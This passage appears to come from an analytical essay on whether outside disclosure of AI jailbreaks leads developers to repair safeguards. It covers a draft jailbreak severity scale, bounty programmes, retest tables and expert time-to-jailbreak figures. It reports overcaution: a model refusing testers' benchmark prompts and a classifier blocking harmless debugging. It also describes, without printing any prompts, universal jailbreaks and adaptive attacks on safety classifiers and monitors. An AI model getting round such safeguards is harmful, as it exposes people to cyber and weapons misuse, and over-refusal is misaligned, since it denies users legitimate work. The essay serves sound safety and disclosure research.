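The time skilled testers need to find a new jailbreak is a better measure of the new classifier's strength than the 99% figure, because the testers can choose their own methods. Before the launch, the British institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Repeating the institute's exercise with the new classifier would show how long that takes now.

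The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The company lists debugging among the benign uses that its classifiers aren't meant to block. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block this behaviour would only weaken the model for defenders. She underestimated Anthropic's ability to block it, but was apparently right that the model would become less useful to defenders.

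Fable 5 was already hard to use for legitimate testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, describes independent organisations that could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. When prompts are passed to Opus 4.8, testers are measuring that weaker model instead of Fable 5.

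At launch, Anthropic also hid some of these restrictions from users. It reduced the quality of answers for people who wanted help training advanced language models. Researchers objected that this hindered public-interest work and made the product hard to trust. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic gave way on Wednesday evening, a day after launch, and began telling those users when it moved them to Opus 4.8. The critics won this change without access to the company's systems or help from the government, though it was a much smaller concession than taking the model off sale.

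### The draft severity scale

Anthropic and the government had argued over severity without a shared way to measure it. Anthropic therefore began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations Mythos to secure their software. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels:

- CJS-0: none, or "informational"
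- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. To choose a level, the assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds them up.

| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output significantly speeds up even expert attackers | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
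| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability (scores 0) |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (scores 0) |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise, for example if no repair is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

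This last rule matters because a developer that grades its own flaws has a reason to understate them. Under the draft, the developer can't calculate a high level and then lower it. But it can still score each axis leniently, and the score for capability gain depends heavily on judgement.

SecurityBrief New Zealand describes two of Anthropic's worked examples. Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, and CJS-0 to a harmless demonstration, taken from tutorials, of a common database attack.

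### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which is free software that many other programs use to record their activity. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and its disclosure in December 2021 set off a worldwide rush to repair affected servers.

If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in early December 2021 and no other tool could have, the capability gain would have been large. The jailbreak would still have scored zero for breadth if it worked on nothing else, and zero for discoverability if only a trusted reporter knew it. The total score could then have understated the danger, but the draft lists a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level.

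Suppose the same jailbreak leads a model to the same flaw today. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops. The jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model behaved the same way both times.

Under this rule, the flaw Amazon reported would probably also rate CJS-0, or informational, if one accepts Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did. Yet that flaw led to the model being taken off the market. The low rating may be right, but Anthropic designed the scale with Amazon just after arguing for that conclusion.

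The moving baseline is sensible for deciding which repair to make first, because blocking one model achieves little if an attacker can use another. It works less well as an industry-wide standard. If five developers sell models that all help with the same attack, each could point to the other four and score its own jailbreak at zero. But a capability that many models share can still do damage. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration.

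On the discoverability axis, a jailbreak that its finder keeps confidential scores lower than the same jailbreak posted online. The difference reflects the immediate danger, but it also means that outside researchers who are most careful about disclosure may see their findings ranked as less urgent.

Other proposals would measure different things. CNAS published four axes on 26 June, before Anthropic's full draft appeared. Three resemble Anthropic's, and the fourth is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or survives a long autonomous task. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce and assess the attack, so that the developer wouldn't be assessing its own model. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a higher score when one technique works on many models from several companies. Anthropic's draft has no axis for that, although shared weaknesses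 are one of the main reasons to coordinate disclosure.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* urges security practitioners to take the proposal seriously and compares it with two decades of experience with scoring software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also support it. In August they called on other developers to join in and to cover other catastrophic risks. They would let someone who finds a jailbreak appeal its grade to an independent expert. Developers would publish how often they overrule these experts, so a company that routinely graded jailbreaks too low would damage its reputation.

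### An open channel for cyber jailbreaks

Until then, people who found a jailbreak had no proper place to report it. Anthropic excluded jailbreaks from its general bug bounty on HackerOne and asked finders to email the company instead.

When the model returned, Anthropic opened a separate HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrasted this open channel with the closed programme for biological and chemical weapons. They add that finders may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. The programme's terms are much better than those of the closed bounties, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, even though the work may take weeks.

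The company also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and would start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. A faster response might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the company had taken the report seriously.

Anthropic promised government officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for their own tests. The law firm Steptoe describes the model's return as conditional and says Anthropic also promised to search for weaknesses in its own security, plan later releases with officials and report abuse of its models. These commitments strengthen the check by government testers, who negotiate with the company, but leave independent researchers with the HackerOne programme.

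### Whether Amazon was an outsider

Anthropic didn't employ Amazon's researchers, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it commissioned their test. But Amazon had close ties to Anthropic. It has invested at least $13 billion in the company since 2023, offers Claude through its cloud service and was among the first companies to receive Mythos. Moussouris says that the researchers ran Mythos alongside Fable 5, a comparison that almost nobody outside Anthropic's chosen partners could have made.

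Amazon's stake in Anthropic makes the report more credible, since an investor gains nothing when the company's best product goes offline, but Amazon also develops competing models. We can't infer much about the researchers from either interest. They may simply have been checking a product their employer was about to sell.

Amazon's influence mattered more than its independence. Its chief executive could speak to the Treasury secretary on the day he raised the problem. By contrast, when Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and guidance on a chemical weapon, he got an automated reply. Amazon's finding had a far greater effect, although it was narrower and, according to Anthropic's tests, gave attackers nothing new.

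Publication played almost no part in this case. Amazon reported the flaw to Anthropic and then to the government, which issued its order before outsiders could examine the evidence. A researcher without those contacts would have had to rely on the press, and testing without permission would have broken Anthropic's usage policy.

### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

The shutdown also gave independent jailbreakers a reason to keep quiet. Pliny the Liberator, who had spotted X's ban on jailbreaking in January, claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said this wasn't a true jailbreak because it had not got past the separate classifiers. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) did call the model jailbroken in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, and wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks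 "was bypassed within days".

In July Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it for fear that releasing it would lead to more model bans. Without the method, the public could not tell whether the claim was true.

Researchers often withhold prompts so that attackers can't use them, but Pliny's stated worry was that the government's reaction could take a useful product away from everyone. Outside testing needs consequences that developers want to avoid. If those consequences also affect millions of users, some people who find flaws will withhold them to protect those users, and the developer could look safer than it is.

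The fear may have been exaggerated. That same month, the British institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, just as the US government lifted its restrictions on access to the model, according to disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called Sol OpenAI's flagship in August, so the finding evidently hadn't led to its withdrawal. But Pliny could not have known which response to expect because, as Anthropic had pointed out on 30 June, governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should make them act.

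## What the cases show about whether disclosure improves safeguards

The Fable 5 dispute ended with a classifier that blocks the technique Amazon reported, but there is no public figure for how well it blocks new techniques. Similar information is missing in most of the other cases.

| Case | Who tested | Access | How the finding became public | How fast the developer acted | Retest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
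| Face analysis, 2018 | Buolamwini and Gebru | Ordinary developer accounts | Private notice, then the press | 66 to 190 days | Same portraits in 2018, new faces in 2019 | Errors on sex fell; large gaps on age remained |
| Nudity in Midjourney, 2024 | Boucher | Ordinary account | News article | Banned Boucher within a day; no known fix | Reporters, days later | Filter still failed |
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers, 2025 | Volunteers competing for prizes | A test version | Anthropic published it | Redesign after 11 months | Paid testers, half the questions new | 13 serious flaws in the old design, 1 in the new, with fewer attempts |
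| ChatGPT and teenagers, 2025 | CCDH | Invented teenagers' accounts and the API | Report | Parental controls in about a month | CCDH in 2025, Common Sense Media in 2026 | Most of the later teen safeguards failed |
| Kumma the bear, 2025 | PIRG | Bought the toy | Report | Off sale within days | After a month and after a year | Repair held |
| Alilo's bunny, 2025 | PIRG | Bought the toy | Report | Promised a review | After a year | Failed again |
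| Grok's public account, 2026 | AI Forensics, CCDH and the press | Public posts | Reports and articles | First limit within 4 days of the first study | AI Forensics, within two weeks | Share of images with minimal clothing fell from half to under 10% |
| Grok's private chatbot, 2026 | Reuters | Ordinary accounts | Article | No known fix | Reuters, after two weeks | Met 67% of requests, down from 82% |
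| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Amazon | Customer and close partner | Government order | New classifier in under three weeks | Anthropic and a US government centre | Over 99% of the reported technique blocked |

Developers clearly changed the product in six of the nine cases. In three of those six (face analysis, Kumma and Grok's public account), people outside the company later found that the change had worked, at least for the reported fault. The table covers well-known cases and leaves out reports that a developer fixed quietly or that nobody answered, so it can't give a general success rate for disclosure.

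### Why some repairs held

The two toys make the clearest comparison because PIRG asked both about similar subjects and both would have been cheap to fix. A year later, the only one that had improved was FoloToy's, and FoloToy was the only company of the two to have lost its supplier.

The Grok case offers a similar comparison within one company. X restricted Grok's public account, which regulators could see, far more effectively than the private chatbot.

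Pressure on a company isn't enough when the problem is hard to fix. OpenAI has to protect teenagers without making ChatGPT refuse adults, and most of the safeguards it built for teenagers failed their first outside test, despite a lawsuit and a regulator's order. The face-analysis companies corrected their errors without a regulator because doing so also gave them a better product to sell.

A precise finding makes a safeguard easier to repair, if the developer wants to repair it, because the developer can run the same test to check whether the fix worked. IBM built its own version of the portrait set within weeks. Precise findings are also harder to dispute. OpenAI could challenge CCDH's results for ChatGPT by arguing about the prompts and the API, but a toy bear that told children where to find knives was hard to defend. Boucher's finding was also easy to reproduce, yet the filter still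 failed when reporters tried it.

Disclosure also makes it tempting to fix only the reported problem. Microsoft and Amazon nearly closed the gap between the sexes that researchers were measuring, but a large gap between age groups remained, which only a retest with new material could reveal. A developer who expects such a retest has more reason to fix the underlying weakness.

### An invented example of a narrow fix

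Suppose a researcher writes 200 prompts of the same general kind, and all of them get past a chatbot's safeguards. She reports 100 to the developer and withholds the other 100. The developer releases a fix, and she runs all 200 again.

| | Got through before the fix | Got through after it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 reported prompts | 100 | 1 |
| 100 withheld prompts | 100 | 60 |

The developer can truthfully announce that the fix blocks 99% of the reported prompts, but new prompts of the same kind still succeed 60% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three new prompts works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A sample of 100 puts the true failure rate on new prompts between about 50% and 70%, so chance doesn't explain the poor result.

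A developer could also mix the two kinds of prompts. If its test set held 900 variations on the reported prompts and 100 new ones, and the fix blocked them at the same rates as before, it would block 931 of 1,000. The reported block rate would be 93%, although the fix was no better.

The researcher learned more by writing the withheld prompts before she reported anything. If she had written them afterwards and found that 60 got through, she couldn't have told whether the fix had helped. The old version might have let through 100 of them, or only the same 60, in which case the fix blocked none. Developers often withdraw or update old versions, so she might not have been able to check. Transluce's disclosure policy makes this kind of test possible by letting its staff keep some attack prompts from the developer.

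Real repairs can generalise much better than this one. Anthropic's did when it trained a classifier on the earlier attacks from its bounty and tested it on the later ones.

### How long an expert needs to break in

The UK AI Security Institute avoids the problem of stale prompts by letting its testers use any method and measuring how long they take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to forbidden questions about biology. They needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

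The testers also had to invent a jailbreak for the second system, whereas for the first they only had to find and apply one that was already public. Developers can use outsiders' reports to block public jailbreaks, which matters because many more people can look up an attack than can devise one. The institute thinks a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar jailbreak.

Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and they may have come from different companies. The institute has tested more than 30 systems and found a universal jailbreak for every one whose safeguards it attacked. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. The institute saw much less progress outside biology. It also saw little progress for models that people can download, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't patch copies it no longer controls.

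Later figures concern cyberattacks:

| System | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes | A public jailbreak worked |
| Unnamed, six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours | Testers had to invent one |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | It worked on every malicious request in the test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours | Testers could see how the safeguards were judging them |

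These figures don't show that progress stopped at around seven hours, because the time needed for a jailbreak depends heavily on the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the head of the institute's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biology but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. If cyberattacks were among those subjects, six hours would be a large improvement. The talk leaves that unclear, and the biology figures can't serve as a baseline for cyberattacks.

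Access also differed. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the institute's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker sees none of this and would presumably need longer. The testers found universal jailbreaks in every round, including some that worked throughout long hacking tasks and didn't seem to reduce the model's skill. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

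The testers' tools also improve. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a profile first published in *The New York Times*, describes the team using its own algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. Better automation can reduce the hours an expert spends on an attack even while the safeguard gets stronger. The institute could separate the two effects by attacking an old model with its newest tools, if the developer still had one running.

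The GPT-5.5 case shows that a fix can go unverified even when the developer cooperates with the tester. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. Although the finding was serious and reproducible, nobody outside OpenAI could say how well the updates worked.

### Whether old jailbreaks still work

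Known jailbreaks usually become less effective on later models. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 published methods on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. Success rates fell overall in newer models, most clearly within a single series. The paper counts an attack as successful only if the answer is concrete and complete and does what the attacker asked for. A looser grader would also count it as a safeguard failure when a model agrees to a harmful request but writes something useless, as may happen.

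But *JailMeter* also found that larger models can be more vulnerable once an attack gets past their safety training, because they follow complicated instructions better.

*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) found that its jailbreak was much less effective on GPT-5.6 Sol after updates and disclosure, but still partly worked.

OpenAI reports a better result for Astra. Neither the earlier cyber jailbreaks it repeated nor systematic variations on them produced a working exploit that met its benchmark's standard. Searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got help with exploits, and OpenAI then worked to block those. Hall's count of known jailbreaks that worked on Anthropic's models also fell steeply up to Fable 5.

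Safeguards that improve in one version can weaken in the next. Franco (2026), who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran matched attacks on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Resistance rose with Fable 5, then mostly fell back with Fable 5.1. This may be because developers also try to block fewer harmless requests, which can let some attacks through again. A researcher who retested only Fable 5 would have recorded an improvement that mostly disappeared in the next version.

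SecureBio measured that tradeoff in OpenAI's models. It gave the same kind of biology test to GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, both with safeguards. The share of requests that the model should have refused but didn't fell from 33.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 17.1% with Astra. The share of harmless requests blocked, which is an annoyance to legitimate biologists, rose from 1% to 4.7%. SecureBio did this work with OpenAI's cooperation, and the figures appear in OpenAI's system card.

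The best evidence on whether publication alone leads to repairs comes from comparing several developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Gleave, FAR.AI built about 1,500 attacks, mostly by combining jailbreaks that were already public. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model below an estimated cost of $14,000. It found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each costing less than $300.

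All four developers could have read about the same public techniques, but apparently only two had done enough to stop them. Publication gave every developer the chance to respond but didn't ensure that they all would.

Even the two that passed weren't secure against new attacks. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the tester studies each refusal and tries again, and Gleave presents the test as a minimum standard. The British institute's testers did use adaptive attacks, and they broke Sol repeatedly before its launch. The two results don't contradict each other, because those testers had inside information and OpenAI had blocked their specific jailbreaks by the time it released the model. But a reader who saw only the leaderboard could easily overestimate how hard Sol was to break.

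### What else could explain an improvement

Suppose an outsider reports a jailbreak to OpenAI in August and finds in September that it no longer works. The report may have prompted the fix, or OpenAI's own staff may have found the weakness first.

Developers do much of this work themselves. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing time on a standard data-centre chip. With the best attack it found, the model could solve 83% of a set of hacking tasks when OpenAI switched off the blocking, 10% with the safeguards on, and none after further work on the safeguards.

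The gain from Sol to Astra also came largely from OpenAI's own work, at least in refusal training. On one set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.5 refused 11.5%, Sol 5.8% and Astra 97.3%. OpenAI's own attacker models had written the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so the earlier scores are lower than they would be on a neutral test. Astra's score still reflects more than memorised prompts, because half came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of the training. This refusal training alone could have stopped an outsider's old jailbreak from working on Astra.

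Commercial pressure has similar effects. Anthropic needed a new classifier to resume selling Fable 5, and would have had a strong reason to build one even if it thought the reported flaw was trivial.

The UK AI Security Institute found little support for another possible explanation, that smarter models are better at recognising attacks. It compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them. This is compatible with *JailMeter*'s finding that newer models resist known attacks better, because a newer model may have had more safety training as well as being more capable.

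Missing records also make it hard to tell whether disclosure improved a safeguard. If a tester in a closed bounty reports a flaw under a confidentiality agreement and the developer fixes it, a critic who published something similar may get the credit. And developers change models without announcing it, which is one possible reason GPT-4o scored differently in CCDH's two API tests.

### The case that disclosure caused repairs

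The strongest evidence comes from developers who have said what they changed and why. OpenAI says it processed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the British institute, some of which led to product fixes, changes in policy enforcement or further training of its classifiers. The institute also found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's monitoring system, which OpenAI used to improve the system and measure the improvement. Anthropic has credited government testers with a finding that led it to restructure its safeguards.

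Companies benefit from appearing to cooperate with governments, so their thanks alone are weak evidence that disclosure improved safeguards. Details of what they changed are stronger evidence. If a developer trains a classifier on particular jailbreaks and then tests it against them, those jailbreaks clearly contributed, even if the company would eventually have improved the classifier without them.

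These testers worked by agreement and had access that ordinary researchers don't. Kumma is the clearest case involving outsiders without a contract, because the accounts contain no sign that FoloToy was already working on a fix when PIRG published.

However, IBM said it had started on its new face-analysis model before it received the audit. The FAR.AI test also gives some reason to doubt that disclosure improves jailbreak defences, since the same published techniques led to strong defences at two companies and weak ones at two others. A sceptic could argue that disclosure makes little difference, because a developer willing to spend heavily on safeguards will find most flaws itself, while one that isn't willing will ignore the reports.

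The sceptic's argument goes too far, because even a developer that spent heavily missed important weaknesses. OpenAI ran its very large automated search on GPT-5.6 and had four private firms attack the model for more than a month, but the British institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round. Outsiders can also affect how much a developer spends. X tightened Grok after regulators took an interest, and Anthropic built a new classifier after Amazon's report reached the government.

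Disclosure more plausibly helps a developer that is already working on its safeguards find weaknesses and fix them sooner. If a developer isn't working on them, a report seems to achieve little unless ignoring it would bring consequences from a supplier, a regulator or the public.

### An experiment that could measure the effect

A research group could test whether reporting flaws leads to repairs by collecting separate flaws in one product, reporting only a random half, and checking all of them after 60 days. In-house work, commercial pressure and new models would affect both halves alike, so a higher repair rate among the reported flaws would be the effect of reporting them.

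The experiment needn't be large if the effect is strong. If developers repaired 80% of reported flaws within that time and 40% of the others, about 23 flaws in each half would be enough to detect the difference by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more.

The group could do this only with flaws that are safe to leave unreported for two months, such as poor advice on tenants' rights, and would have to report the withheld half at the end. That rules out universal jailbreaks for weapons, so the result might not apply to them. The flaws would also need to have different causes, because otherwise one repair could fix flaws in both halves and hide the effect of reporting.
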